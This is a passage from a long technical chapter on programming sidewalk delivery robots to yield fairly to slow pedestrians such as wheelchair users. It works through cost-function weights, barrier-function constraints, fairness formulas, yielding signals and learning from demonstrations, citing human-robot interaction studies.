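A person's movement is better evidence of which side they want to pass on than local custom is. If someone four metres away starts drifting left, the robot should leave that side free, even if the local custom is to pass on the other.

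## Writing the rule into the robot's planner

A robot cannot follow an instruction such as "yield to pedestrians" until an engineer has turned it into something the planner can calculate. One way is to assign a penalty for delaying people and have the planner weigh it against the robot's own delay. The other is to forbid the robot to enter a space that a person also needs. The two methods can produce different behavior even when engineers intend the same policy, and people who move slowly are the most likely to notice the difference.

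### Putting a price on a person's delay

A cost function that takes waiting into account could look like this:

cost = T_R + w × T_P + k × I

T_R is the number of seconds the robot waits, T_P is the number of seconds the person waits because of the robot, and I measures how far the robot intrudes on the person's space. The weight w is the number of seconds of robot delay that count as much as one second of a person's delay, and k is the number that count as much as one unit of intrusion.

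Many planners have no such terms. In *Socially-Aware Navigation*, Banisetty, Forer and colleagues (2019) describe a conventional cost function that adds up the distance travelled, the distance to the goal, the deviation from the planned route and the risk of collision. It treats a person like any other obstacle. They added a penalty of e^(1/x) when the robot is x metres from somebody and within 1.5 metres of them. The penalty is about 1.9 at 1.5 metres, 2.7 at one metre and 7.4 at half a metre. This makes the robot less likely to brush past people, but the function has no penalty for keeping them waiting.

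Weights are also easy to misread. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) gives its human term a weight of 1,000,000, against 5,000 for keeping to the path and 1,000 for reaching the goal. These terms measure different things, so the weights don't mean that a person counts a thousand times as much as the goal. T_R and T_P, by contrast, are both in seconds, so w has a plain meaning that a council or a hospital can debate.

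T_P depends on what the engineer compares the person's wait with. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the time a pedestrian would take with no robot there from the time they take with it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) tests three comparisons for self-driving cars: the car is absent, the car does all it can to help, or the car carries on as before. In one simulation, a human driver wanted to turn right as the self-driving car approached from the left. With either of the first two comparisons, the car slowed to let the driver go. With the third, it went first, because the driver would have had to slow down for it anyway. At the scaffolding, the third comparison would count the person's wait as no delay, so the robot would go first whatever the value of w. The calculations below therefore compare the person's wait with what it would be if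 there were no robot on the sidewalk.

### Solving the narrow sidewalk

Suppose the robot and a person reach opposite ends of the 12-metre passage at the same moment. If the robot goes first, the person waits 8 seconds. If the robot yields, it waits 8.6 seconds for the walking adult or 12 seconds for the wheelchair user. If the intrusion is the same either way, it cancels out, and the robot yields when w × 8 is greater than its own wait.

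| w | w × 8 | Walking adult (robot waits 8.6 s) | Wheelchair user (12 s) | Person with a walking frame (20 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.0 | Robot goes first | Robot goes first | Robot goes first |
| 1.2 | 9.6 | Robot yields | Robot goes first | Robot goes first |
| 1.6 | 12.8 | Robot yields | Robot yields | Robot goes first |
| 2.6 | 20.8 | Robot yields | Robot yields | Robot yields |

With w at 1.2, the engineer has valued people's time above the robot's and hasn't mentioned disability, yet the robot yields to the walker and makes the wheelchair user wait. Lowering w to 1.0 removes the difference by making the walker wait too, which doesn't help the wheelchair user. The robot yields to both only when w is above 1.5, and to the person with the walking frame only when w is above 2.5.

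The length of the passage makes no difference. If the passage is L metres long, the person waits L / v_R seconds and the robot waits L / v_P, where v_R and v_P are the speeds of the robot and the person. L cancels out, and the robot yields only if

v_P > v_R / w

The choice of w therefore sets a minimum speed for the people the robot yields to. When w is 1.2, anyone moving slower than 1.25 metres per second has to wait. A faster robot makes more people wait, because it clears the passage sooner and so delays each person less. A robot travelling at Pennsylvania's limit of 5.4 metres per second would yield to the wheelchair user only if w exceeded 5.4.

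The software is working as specified. Letting the quicker party go first minimizes the weighted total waiting time, which is what the engineer asked for. An engineer who tested the planner only with adults who walk briskly would see the robot yield to them politely.

### What else a weight can trade away

A weighted sum can sacrifice safety as well as time. The planner in *TASC* (2026) learned from a reward (which works like a cost with the sign reversed) that penalised running out of time as heavily as a collision. With ten virtual pedestrians, the robot seldom ran out of time but had a collision rate of 17.4%. The simulation exaggerates the problem because its pedestrians would walk into a stopped robot, which made waiting less useful than it would be among real people. *TASC* still recommends an explicit limit on collisions instead of a weight, and warns that a rule to stop is not enough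 by itself.

The opposite problem is a robot that gives up too much. Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that a weight sets no limit on the robot's losses, so a robot that values people highly may back away from them or never finish its task. They add an "inconvenience budget":

(c − c₀) / c₀ ≤ B

Here c is the cost of the robot's path, c₀ is the cost of the path it would take if nobody were there, and B is the largest increase allowed. Their simulations used B = 0.2 and a cost that combined distance and changes in speed.

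If the same budget is measured in time, its effect depends heavily on the period it covers. Twenty per cent of the 8 seconds in the passage is 1.6 seconds, so the robot would yield to nobody. Twenty per cent of a ten-minute trip is two minutes, enough to wait for ten wheelchair users, but the eleventh would have to wait for the robot because the first ten had used up the budget. Running out of budget is a sensible trigger for calling an operator or changing the route, but a poor reason for going ahead of somebody.

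### Forbidding the robot to take the space

A hard constraint removes some movements before the planner compares any costs. For a narrow passage, it could allow the robot to enter only if nobody is inside and

A ≥ C + m

where A is the number of seconds until the next person reaches the passage, C is the number of seconds the robot needs to get through it, and m is a safety margin in seconds. If somebody is already at the entrance, A is zero and the robot waits for as long as they need, since nothing in the constraint compares their time with its own.

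Engineers often enforce constraints with a control barrier function. This is a quantity, h, that is positive while the robot is where it may be and falls to zero at the limit. The software accepts only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −c × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and c sets how fast the robot may approach the limit. Let h be the distance to a stopping line in front of the scaffolding, and let c be 1 per second. The robot may then do at most 1 metre per second when it is a metre from the line and half that when it is half a metre away, so it slows smoothly and never crosses. When the passage is free, the software removes the line.

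The shape of a constraint matters in tight places. Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, used barrier functions on a four-legged inspection robot underground. Their software alters the planned velocity as little as it can while keeping every point that the laser scanner detects outside an ellipse around the robot:

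(x / a)² + (y / b)² ≥ 1

The point is x metres ahead of the robot's centre and y metres to the side, and a and b are half the length and half the width of the ellipse. They rejected the usual circle as too conservative for narrow passages. For example, a robot one metre long and half a metre wide needs a circle 1.12 metres across but an ellipse 0.71 metres wide. With the circle, the robot would treat a 0.9-metre doorway as blocked.

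Some constraints can be broken at a penalty. Geldenbott and Leung's planner was penalised for coming within one metre of people but not forbidden to, which ensured that the calculation always had a solution. In their simulations it still kept the one-metre separation, while a planner with a heavier penalty but no allowance for the person's reaction occasionally came closer. Buyers should ask what a robot does when its constraints conflict.

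If the planner treats yielding as a hard constraint, it fails by stopping the robot. In the same simulations of nearly head-on meetings, a cautious planner that assumed people would keep a constant velocity froze almost at once and left the simulated person to do most of the avoiding. Tan and colleagues compared three planners in 7,488 simulated runs with artificial pedestrians. One pulled aside early and waited, one reacted late, and one assumed that both parties would adjust. Pulling aside early delayed pedestrians by an average of 1.06 seconds, compared with 1.25 for reacting late, but the robot had not finished its trip after 45 seconds in 13% of runs, compared with 7% for reacting late. The planner that shared the adjustment delayed people least, by 0.65 seconds. However, it depends on people being able to adjust, and none of the simulated pedestrians had the dimensions of a wheelchair.

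### Breaking a deadlock

In *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023) report that earlier barrier-function methods prevent collisions but not deadlock, in which each party waits for the other. They review several ways of breaking the symmetry that causes it. Random nudges are simple but send robots on wasteful detours. Fixed rules, such as always moving right, work better but often fail with more than three robots. First come, first served can cause long waits when several arrive together, and auctions require everyone to bid, which pedestrians can't be expected to do.

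Their own method changes the robots' speeds slightly before they meet, so that one arrives first. It uses an auction only if the speeds are identical, which suggests the faster robot normally goes first. That rule is harmless between robots, but at the scaffolding it would put the wheelchair user last again.

Cathcart, Santos and colleagues, in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, tackled the symmetry between a robot and a person who are heading straight for each other. Their planner stores a number, z, which they call the robot's opinion. A positive z means passing on the left, a negative one means passing on the right, and the size of z is the strength of the preference. It changes according to

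dz/dt = −d × z + u × tanh(α × z + γ × s + b)

The first term pulls z back towards zero at a rate set by d. The tanh function turns the bracketed expression into a number between −1 and 1. Inside the brackets, α weights the robot's current preference, γ weights s, which is an estimate of the person's preferred side based on their heading, and b is any built-in bias. The multiplier u, called attention, grows as the person approaches.

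If the person walks straight at an unbiased robot, s and b are zero. While z is small, tanh(α × z) is almost the same as α × z, so the equation becomes

dz/dt ≈ (u × α − d) × z

When u is below d / α, the bracket is negative and any slight preference fades, so the robot drives straight on. When u is above d / α, the preference grows, and even a little sensor noise is enough to send the robot firmly to one side. In the researchers' head-on trials, d was 0.5 and α was 0.1, so the critical level of attention was 5.

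They ran 90 of these trials with a wheeled robot in an open laboratory. The unbiased robot always picked a side, even when the person ignored it. When the robot had a built-in bias that conflicted with the person's choice, it set off the wrong way and then switched. The robot passed closest to people who ignored it, presumably because only the robot was making room.

This works well when a person and a robot keep sidestepping the same way in a corridor, but it doesn't settle who enters the scaffolding first, because the robot moves at constant speed and only steers. *AVOCADO* (2024) notes that planners of this kind also don't guarantee that the robot avoids a collision. It uses the same mathematics to judge whether the other party is cooperating, and leaves collision avoidance to a separate calculation. *Socially-Aware Opinion-Based Navigation with Oval Limit Cycles* (2024) instead surrounds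 each person with a virtual field that pushes the robot away.

Alghamdi and Park (2025), in *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors*, extended the method to the order of passing. Each robot has an opinion about every possible order (two orders for two robots, 120 for five). It compares the others' movements with those expected under each order and gradually favours the order that fits. When two simulated robots had equally strong and opposite preferences, each went first about half the time.

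An even split is fair between robots, but a person shouldn't have to wait half the time. A designer could use the equation's bias term to favour "person first", so that the robot would go ahead only if the person clearly held back. The idea is promising for people, but so far the tests have involved only simulated robots that knew one another's destinations.

### Four principles of fairness

The mathematics so far does not determine what the robot owes to a slow person. In *Fair navigation planning*, Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) expressed philosophical principles of fair distribution as formulas for robots. Let U₁ be how well the walker fares and U₂ how well the wheelchair user fares, with higher numbers better.

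| Principle | Formula |
|---|---|
| Equality | Maximise U₁ + U₂ − q × (the gap between U₁ and U₂); the strict form requires U₁ = U₂ |
| Help for the worst-off | Maximise whichever of U₁ and U₂ is smaller |
| A guaranteed minimum | Maximise U₁ + U₂, with neither allowed below a floor F |
| Extra weight for the worse-off | Maximise √U₁ + √U₂ |

In the first formula, q sets how heavily inequality counts. The square root in the last formula could be replaced by any function that rises more and more slowly, so that the same improvement matters more to someone who has less.

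Using the formulas requires a measure of how well each person fares. One option is 20 minus the number of seconds between a person reaching the passage and leaving it. The 20 comes from the slowest outcome, in which the wheelchair user waits for 8 seconds and moves for 12. In this example, the robot meets the walker and the wheelchair user separately on the same trip, and q is 1.

| Robot yields to | U₁ | U₂ | Robot's total wait | Equality | Worst-off | Extra weight |
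|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.4 | 0 | 0 s | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Walker only | 11.4 | 0 | 8.6 s | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Wheelchair user only | 3.4 | 8 | 12 s | 6.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Both | 11.4 | 8 | 20.6 s | 16 | 8 | 6.2 |

All three scores are highest when the robot yields to both people. The scores are more useful if the operator limits the robot's total waiting time to 12 seconds, so that it cannot yield to both. Yielding to either person alone then saves 8 seconds and gives the same sum of U₁ and U₂, so a planner that also counts the robot's time yields to the walker, who requires a shorter wait. Scoring by equality, help for the worst-off or extra weight instead favors yielding to the wheelchair user.

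What the guaranteed minimum requires of the robot depends entirely on the floor, F. If F is 5, nobody may take more than 15 seconds, and the robot has to yield to both people. If F is 0, it doesn't have to yield to anyone. But a floor is the easiest of the four rules to write into a permit, and an inspector can check it with a stopwatch.

Strict equality works worst. No row in the table satisfies it, because the wheelchair user takes 3.4 seconds longer than the walker even when the robot yields to both. The robot could satisfy it only by holding up the walker for those 3.4 seconds. If U measured only waiting, yielding to both and yielding to neither would satisfy strict equality equally well.

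Brandão and colleagues found a similar effect when they studied whom a robot finds rather than whom it yields to. They used the 2011 census to simulate a rescue drone searching Oxford after a disaster. A thorough search around the drone's base in the city centre found mostly students. More than half the people found were aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% of the city's population. A planner that also tried to match the city's mix of ages reduced that share to 17–22%.

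The drone found fewer people on the fairest routes, because older residents live further out and are more scattered. But on one of the planner's routes it found slightly more people than in the thorough search, and the result was also much fairer, so fairness could be improved up to a point without finding fewer people. When the researchers required equal numbers of men and women, the drone found fewer of both than when it only had to match the city's proportions. The drone and the disaster were imaginary, so we can't infer much about real rescues from the percentages, but the example is a good reason to simulate a fairness rule before adopting it.

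Extra weight for the worse-off can also go directly into the cost function. Suppose w is larger for slower people, so that w = K / v_P, with K constant. The robot then yields when K / v_P is greater than v_R / v_P. The person's speed cancels out, so the robot yields to everybody if K is above 1.5, which is the uniform rule, and to nobody if K is lower.

### Whether the customer's wait counts

T_R stands for other people's time, mainly the customer's and the operator's. Setting w to 1 counts a second of the customer's time the same as a second of the pedestrian's. Sun and colleagues suggest making a self-driving car more courteous when it has no passengers, which implies that people aboard should count for more than people elsewhere, such as a customer at home.

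If one second of the pedestrian's time counts as much as ten seconds of the customer's, w is 10 and the robot yields to anyone moving faster than 0.15 metres per second. That covers nearly everybody but leaves out a person who has stopped to rest, to whom the robot has the most reason to yield. A constraint requiring the robot to yield covers that person too.

The customer's delay still matters, especially if they are disabled and rely on deliveries. The operator can allow for it by choosing wider streets, sending the robot out earlier or promising a later delivery time. These choices spread the inconvenience over the whole service, whereas letting the robot go first puts it on whoever happens to be at the scaffolding.

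### A sample rule

The rule below uses a constraint to determine who goes first, and the cost function then ranks the remaining movements. It is for a delivery robot that travels at up to 1.5 metres per second. A place is "narrow" if the robot would leave less than 91 centimetres (36 inches) for somebody to pass. The other figures are starting points, which the operator should adjust after trials with people who use different mobility aids.

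Two existing measures help test the rule. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls a collision "active" if the robot was still moving while the pedestrian was in a defined zone in front of it, and "passive" otherwise. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) measures freezing by the share of time a robot spends below a low speed. That would count proper yielding as a fault, so under the rule, timing starts only when the passage is clear.

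1. The robot enters a narrow place only if nobody is inside and nobody will reach it until at least 2 seconds after the robot has left. It predicts arrivals using the highest speed within its margin of error.
2. Otherwise it waits at least 2 metres from the entrance, at the edge of the sidewalk and off any kerb ramp, with 91 centimetres clear beside it. If it can't leave that much room, it backs up until it can.
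3. It waits until the last member of a group is out, however long that takes. Its cargo and delivery time make no difference unless the city has authorised an exception, which the robot must log.
4. If somebody enters while the robot is inside, it backs out. If another person is behind it, it stops, and a remote operator asks the people which of them can back out more easily.
5. If a person at the entrance hasn't moved for 10 seconds, the robot backs up another 2 metres and signals that it is waiting. After 30 seconds an operator takes over, and may send the robot through only if the person agrees. If a steady stream of people keeps it waiting for three minutes, it takes another route.
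6. The robot passes a staged test if the person gets through no more than 1 second later than they would with no robot there, no active collision occurs, and the robot sets off within 5 seconds of condition 1 being met. It must pass with a walking adult, a wheelchair user and a person with a walking frame, and a good average across the three does not make up for failing with one of them.

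## How a robot shows that it is giving way

A robot waiting two metres short of the scaffolding can look broken down to an adult at the far end. If the adult spends five seconds working out what it is doing before walking through, the robot's wait grows from 8.6 seconds to 13.6. A robot can show that it is giving way through movement, lights, sound or words. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from laboratory robots and online videos.

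### Why stopping is not enough

In *How to Make Nonhumanoid Mobile Robots More Likable*, Kaiser, Glatte and Lauckner tested a boxy hospital transport robot on 29 employees of Bosch, the company that built it. Each person walked towards a narrow gap in a hallway while the robot headed for the same gap, either alongside them or from the opposite end. The robot drove on, stopped 0.8 metres short for five seconds, or moved aside and paused for three seconds.

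People liked the robot about equally well when it stopped and when it moved aside, and far better than when it drove on. Its behaviour explained 80% of the variation in these ratings (η² = 0.80). But people often seemed unsure what to do when the robot only stopped. Two raters who watched the videos judged that people went through without hesitating in 79% of encounters when the robot moved aside, 50% when it only stopped, and 43% when it drove on. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Satisfaction ratings alone would have made stopping look about as effective as moving aside.

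Nearly all the participants had already seen the robot, at least in pictures, so strangers might hesitate more.

A stop is also ambiguous because robots stop for reasons other than yielding. According to *But where are you going*, a safety system that detects a hazard typically triggers an emergency stop, which overrides any considerate movement the designers had planned. So a stop can mean that the robot is yielding, or that it failed to yield and had to make an emergency stop. A robot should finish signalling that it is yielding before the person is close enough to trigger the safety system.

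The problem gets worse with several robots. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a paper on emergency evacuations, describes stopping when a crowd is detected as the industry default, and warns that a group of robots doing this in a narrow corridor creates obstacles.

### People often give way first

A robot's signal that it is giving way is useless if the person has already moved out of the way. *Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, describes what people did when a robot showed no sign of yielding. Researchers steered a 50-kilogram wheeled robot around a former navy base in Amsterdam at 1 metre per second. They deliberately ignored pedestrians and cyclists, stopping only when someone was within half a metre of the robot's front.

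In more than 30 hours, the robot had 427 recorded encounters with people on a collision course. People failed to give way in only 13 of them, or 3%. Five of those 13 were among the robot's only 14 encounters with people who were standing still.

The observers also rated how late people gave way, on a scale from 1 (very early) to 7 (at the last minute). The average was 3.22 on paths about 1.5 metres wide and 3.55 on wider ones. People on their own gave way earlier than pairs, and pairs earlier than larger groups. Men gave way very slightly earlier than women. Older people gave way later than younger ones on narrow paths, but earlier on wide ones. Zhou suggests that some older people moved less easily and expected the robot to accommodate them.

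That is plausible, but the observers guessed people's ages, and the difference between path widths is only a third of a point. Zhou gives no effect sizes or significance tests for these patterns because the aim was to find factors worth studying, not to measure their influence. Zhou also notes that the sample contained few vulnerable pedestrians.

The researchers interviewed 60 people straight after their encounters, in 32 interviews. People who had met the robot on a narrow street were more likely to want it to change its behaviour. In 12 encounters they felt this strongly, and in nine of those they had given way early or very early, so stepping aside early didn't mean they were happy to do it.

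In a pilot with a cardboard robot, some people gave way from more than 15 metres away. A robot that waits until it reaches a doorway to show that it will yield is too late for them.

### Slowing down or backing up at a doorway

*Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (Hetherington, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared five ways for a robot to yield. The 102 online participants watched silent videos, filmed from a pedestrian's viewpoint, of a wheeled robot approaching at 0.7 metres per second while it and the pedestrian headed for the same door at the side. Depending on the video, the robot stopped abruptly at the door, slowed down over the last metre, stopped and reversed 10 centimetres, stopped and turned away from the door, or stopped and turned twice towards the door, rather like someone waving another person through.

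After each video, participants said who should go first and rated the robot on seven-point scales. Reversing scored highest for both ease of understanding and trust, but its lead over turning towards the door, which came second on both, was not significant. For ease of understanding, reversing scored 0.8 points above stopping, 0.7 above slowing down and 0.5 above turning away. For trust, it scored 0.35 points above stopping and slowing down. The choice of signal had a medium effect on understanding (partial η² = 0.08) and a small one on trust (0.04).

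When the robot reversed, 85% of participants correctly said that they should go first, compared with 75% when it only stopped. Both percentages look inflated because every test video showed a yielding robot, so a person who always answered "me" would have scored 100%. The difference between the two signals is more informative, but it amounts to about ten people.

Slowing down did no better than stopping, which surprised the researchers. They cite an experiment on self-driving cars in which smooth, early braking helped pedestrians decide sooner whether the car was yielding. But a car can slow down by much more than this robot, which began to slow only a metre from the door. A robot that slows earlier might do better.

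Early signals seem to help when a robot and a person meet head-on in a hallway and only have to choose which side to pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a measure of how people moved improved when the robot signalled its passing side. One version of the signal still had this effect when pedestrians were distracted by a task, even though their ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly.

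### How far to back up

The doorway videos don't show whether reversing saves real people any time. *Back-off* (Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler, 2021) also began with videos. At a university and in public spaces, 167 people watched a robot back off to yield at a bottleneck, along with three other movements. They found the back-off the easiest to understand.

They then had 78 people meet a real robot and measured how efficiently the people moved. The robot stopped and waited, made a short back-off (19 centimetres in one second), or made a long one (54 centimetres in three seconds). In their second encounter, people who met the short back-off moved more efficiently than those who met a robot that just stopped. The long back-off worked less well, perhaps because people waited for the robot to finish. By the third encounter, all three strategies delayed people only slightly.

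Familiarity therefore helps people understand that a robot is giving way. Hospital staff who pass the same robot every day would soon learn what a stop means, so a clear signal matters more to visitors. But the advantage of the short back-off appeared in the second encounter, and many visitors will meet the robot only once.

Reinhardt and Bengler (2021), in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, asked how the movement should change with the robot's size. In virtual reality, 50 people, mostly young students, adjusted the back-off of robots modelled on Starship's until it was just long enough to show that the robot was yielding. Their answers fit two lines, with all lengths in metres:

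seen from the side: back-off = 0.51 + 0.20 × robot length

seen from the front: back-off = 0.40 + 0.34 × robot length

Seen from the side, a robot half a metre long needs to reverse 61 centimetres, and a robot one metre long needs only 71. Both distances are much greater than the 19 centimetres that worked in the real encounters. The participants had first seen a demonstration in which the robot reversed 1.2 metres, which may have led them to choose longer movements. But the durations they preferred averaged almost exactly one second, the same as the short back-off. Reinhardt and Bengler think duration may matter more than distance, which would give designers a simpler target.

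Neither experiment covers a long passage like the one at the scaffolding. A robot that backs straight off by 19 centimetres looks about 9% smaller to someone two metres away, but only about 1% smaller to someone 14 metres away, who will hardly notice. Backing off is therefore a signal for doorways, where people are close. If the robot 14 metres away instead moves half a metre to the side, it shifts by two degrees in the person's view, about four times the width of the full moon.

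### Moving aside and stopping

Zhou's dissertation also reports a laboratory study of what people want from a robot that has already annoyed them. Twelve people with design experience walked along paths 0.8 to 1.2 metres wide while an operator drove a small wheeled robot that followed, blocked or overtook them. The participants pressed a button whenever the robot's behaviour seemed inappropriate. They did so 139 times, mostly because the robot blocked their way (59) or accelerated (48). A week later, they watched recordings of those moments and rated twelve possible robot responses from −2 (strongly inappropriate) to +2 (strongly appropriate).

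| What the robot might do next | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Move aside and stop | 1.19 |
| Move aside | 1.01 |
| Back up and stop | 0.54 |
| Back up | 0.35 |
| Slow down and announce its next action | 0.16 |
| Stop | 0.06 |
| Stop quickly | −0.16 |
| Carry on | −1.43 |

Moving aside and stopping was rated 1.13 points higher than stopping alone. Zhou gives no standardized effect size but reports that the best-rated response differed significantly from each of the others. The test assumes that the ratings are independent, but the same 12 people supplied all of them, so the evidence is weaker than the significance levels imply. The participants also imagined the responses rather than experiencing them.

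Participants' preferences depended on how the researchers asked. Of the 11 who accepted the idea of one response for most situations, eight chose stopping when they had to suggest the response themselves. After seeing the list, all 11 thought it important that the robot move away. People may ask for a robot that stops because they haven't considered anything better. Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem (2024) add in *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors* that in all 139 instances participants proposed changing the robot's behavior, never their own.

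Backing up worked best at the doorway but did much worse here, probably because of the layout. Hetherington and colleagues' robot reversed away from a door at its side, which cleared the person's route. On a straight path, a reversing robot stays in front of the person. Hetherington and colleagues draw the same distinction and recommend moving aside where reversing would block the way. At the scaffolding, the sample rule requires the robot to pull over to the edge of the sidewalk, which also signals its decision to yield.

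### Lights, sounds and words

Eleven of Zhou's 12 participants wanted the robot to communicate in some additional way, and eight favoured speech or lights. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues compared such signals on a four-legged robot. In an online experiment, 210 people each watched ten short videos of the robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or setting off, and chose from six options what they thought it would do next.

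With no signal, people read the robot correctly about 14% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Body movements such as leaning or crouching raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. But body movement also made people slightly less confident, so a person who has read the robot correctly may still hesitate.

The speech and text signals stated the answer in words, for example "turning left", which makes their results less surprising. The videos also showed the robot's display enlarged. On a street, traffic can drown out speech, and a person has to be on the right side of the robot to read its screen. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may exaggerate how well such signals work, and that passers-by may not share a language. Still, a robot that can ask people to step aside can just as easily tell them that it is waiting.

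### Whom each signal leaves out

Every signal depends on a sense, a position or a skill that some people lack.

| Signal | Who may miss it | Whom it may hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing or stopping | Blind people; anyone too far away to judge its speed | Anyone who needs the space where it stops |
| Backing up | Blind people; anyone watching from far in front | Anyone behind the robot |
| Moving aside | Blind people | Cane users who follow a wall; anyone who needs the kerb ramp |
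| Lights | Blind people; some people with low vision or colour blindness | Anyone sensitive to flashing |
| Sound or speech | Deaf people; anyone in heavy traffic noise | People who find noise painful |
| Text | Blind people; young children; anyone who can't read the language | Anyone who has to come closer to read it |

None of the experiments on these signals includes separate results for blind people, deaf people or wheelchair users, though other researchers may have run such tests. An 85% success rate among people watching silent videos doesn't show whether the signals work for someone who can't see the robot.

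Two people with low vision interviewed for *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* used robots' indicator lights when other noise drowned out the robots. But some lights were too small or dim to see, and a colour-blind participant had trouble telling their colours apart. Green for "waiting" and red for "moving" would be hard for that person to distinguish. A large light that is steady in one state and pulses slowly in the other would make the two states easier to tell apart.

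A robot on a sidewalk should combine signals, because deaf people can miss speech and blind people can miss lights. Cohen and colleagues found that adding a second signal to speech, text or lights did not make people more accurate. That result doesn't count against combining signals on a sidewalk, because the test depended on people seeing the videos, and people who have understood one signal gain little from another.

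The wording of a spoken message matters most for people who can't check whether it is true. If a robot says "go ahead", a blind person may take this to mean that the way is clear, even when a cyclist is coming up behind the robot. "Robot waiting on your left" is safer because it describes only what the robot is doing and where it is.

Hetherington and colleagues ask how someone behind a reversing robot would react, but didn't test it. The danger depends on speed. In virtual reality, people standing in front of a half-metre robot preferred it to reverse at up to about 1.2 metres per second, which is nearly an adult's walking pace and six times the maximum in the real encounters. A robot should back off slowly, and only when its rear sensors show that the space is free. If someone is behind it, it should stay put and use a light and speech instead. It may also have to make clear whom it is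 yielding to, since people on either side could each think the signal is meant for them.

The signal must also last as long as the person needs. Kaiser and colleagues' robot moved aside for three seconds and then returned to its route, whatever the person did. A wheelchair user who trusted that signal at the scaffolding would be three metres into the passage when the robot set off again. The robot should keep signalling until its sensors show that the person has left the passage.

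The robot can help a deafblind pedestrian such as Girma only by waiting far enough to one side that they can pass without needing to know it is there.

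## Learning to yield from human behaviour

Engineers chose all the rules, distances and signals described so far. A robot can also learn how to move from demonstration data (recordings of people walking or steering robots) or from people's opinions of its movements. Learning is attractive because people move through doorways and crowds well but find it hard to explain how. However, a recording of what people did doesn't establish who should have yielded.

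The scaffolding example makes the methods easy to compare. Suppose an operator steers the robot to one end of the passage 100 times, and each time the walking adult reaches the other end at the same moment. The operator lets the adult go first 80 times and drives in first the other 20.

### Copying what the operator did

Behaviour cloning trains software to do what the demonstrator did in the same situation. It goes wrong when demonstrators do different things in situations that look alike. Training often penalises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded speeds, and predicting the average minimises that penalty. If the operator stopped 80 times and entered 20 times at 1.5 metres per second, the average is 0.3 metres per second. The robot would creep into the passage at that speed, which the operator never did, and occupy it for 40 seconds.

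Cloning works better where there is room for both parties. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, trained a planner on recordings of people steering robots around a campus. Fourteen people then stood in the path of a four-legged robot or walked towards it from ten metres away. On a five-point scale, they rated the trained planner 4.39 for being considerate and 4.71 for safety, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for a standard planner. The standard planner was easy to beat because it wasn't designed to be considerate. Neither encounter tested who goes first at a narrow place.

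The method also copies personal habits. When two operators drove the same route, software could identify the driver from ten seconds of data 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Karnan and colleagues treat both styles as socially acceptable, and both may be. But if one operator waits at doorways and the other doesn't, the robot can't determine from the recordings which one to imitate.

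### Inferring what the operator cared about

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from people's choices to a cost function that would explain them. In early versions, according to Yildirim, Suzer and Ugur (2024), in *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation*, the function was a weighted sum of features that the designer had chosen. For the scaffolding it could be

cost = a × T_R + b × T_P

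where T_R and T_P are again the seconds that the robot and the person wait. A widely used version assumes that demonstrators usually, but not always, choose the cheaper movement:

probability of a movement = e^(−cost) / (the sum of e^(−cost) over all available movements)

The software then looks for the weights, a and b, that make the recorded choices most probable. Yielding to the adult carries a penalty of 8.6a, and going first carries a penalty of 8b. Many pairs of weights reproduce the operator's 80% rate of yielding, because they only have to satisfy 8b − 8.6a = 1.39.

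| a (robot's wait) | b (person's wait) | Predicted yielding to the walking adult | Predicted yielding to the wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 80% | 42% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 80% | 12% |

All three pairs fit the 100 recordings equally well, but they give very different results for the wheelchair user, whom the operator never met. A planner that always picks the better-scoring movement would let the adult through with any of the pairs, but the wheelchair user only with the first. Telling the pairs apart would require recordings of the operator meeting people who move at other speeds, because more recordings of walking adults would not help.

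Choosing the features by hand also brings the designer's assumptions back in, as Yildirim and colleagues point out. If the designer leaves out T_P, the software cannot learn that waiting is a burden to people, however many recordings it is trained on. The researchers propose learning from raw sensor data instead, but have tested the parts of their system only separately, on artificial scenes.

A deeper problem is that the method assumes people choose what they prefer. Two pedestrians might each wait eight seconds at the end of the scaffolding while a robot drives through, one glad of the rest and the other wanting to go first but afraid that the robot won't stop. Their recordings would be identical, so the software would rate waiting as a minor inconvenience for both. In the Amsterdam encounters with a robot that ignored people, most of those who strongly wanted it to change had given way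 early, so software trained only on their movements would count them as satisfied. A robot that retrains on its own logs could make this worse, because each time it pushes in, it records another example of somebody stepping aside.

### Asking people which movement is better

Preference learning replaces recordings with judgements. People see two movements, A and B, and say which they prefer, and the software fits a cost function to their answers:

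probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(cost of A − cost of B))

This is the same formula as before with two movements to choose from, but the data can include movements no operator has made, such as backing out of the scaffolding for a wheelchair user. Researchers can also ask the frightened pedestrian directly.

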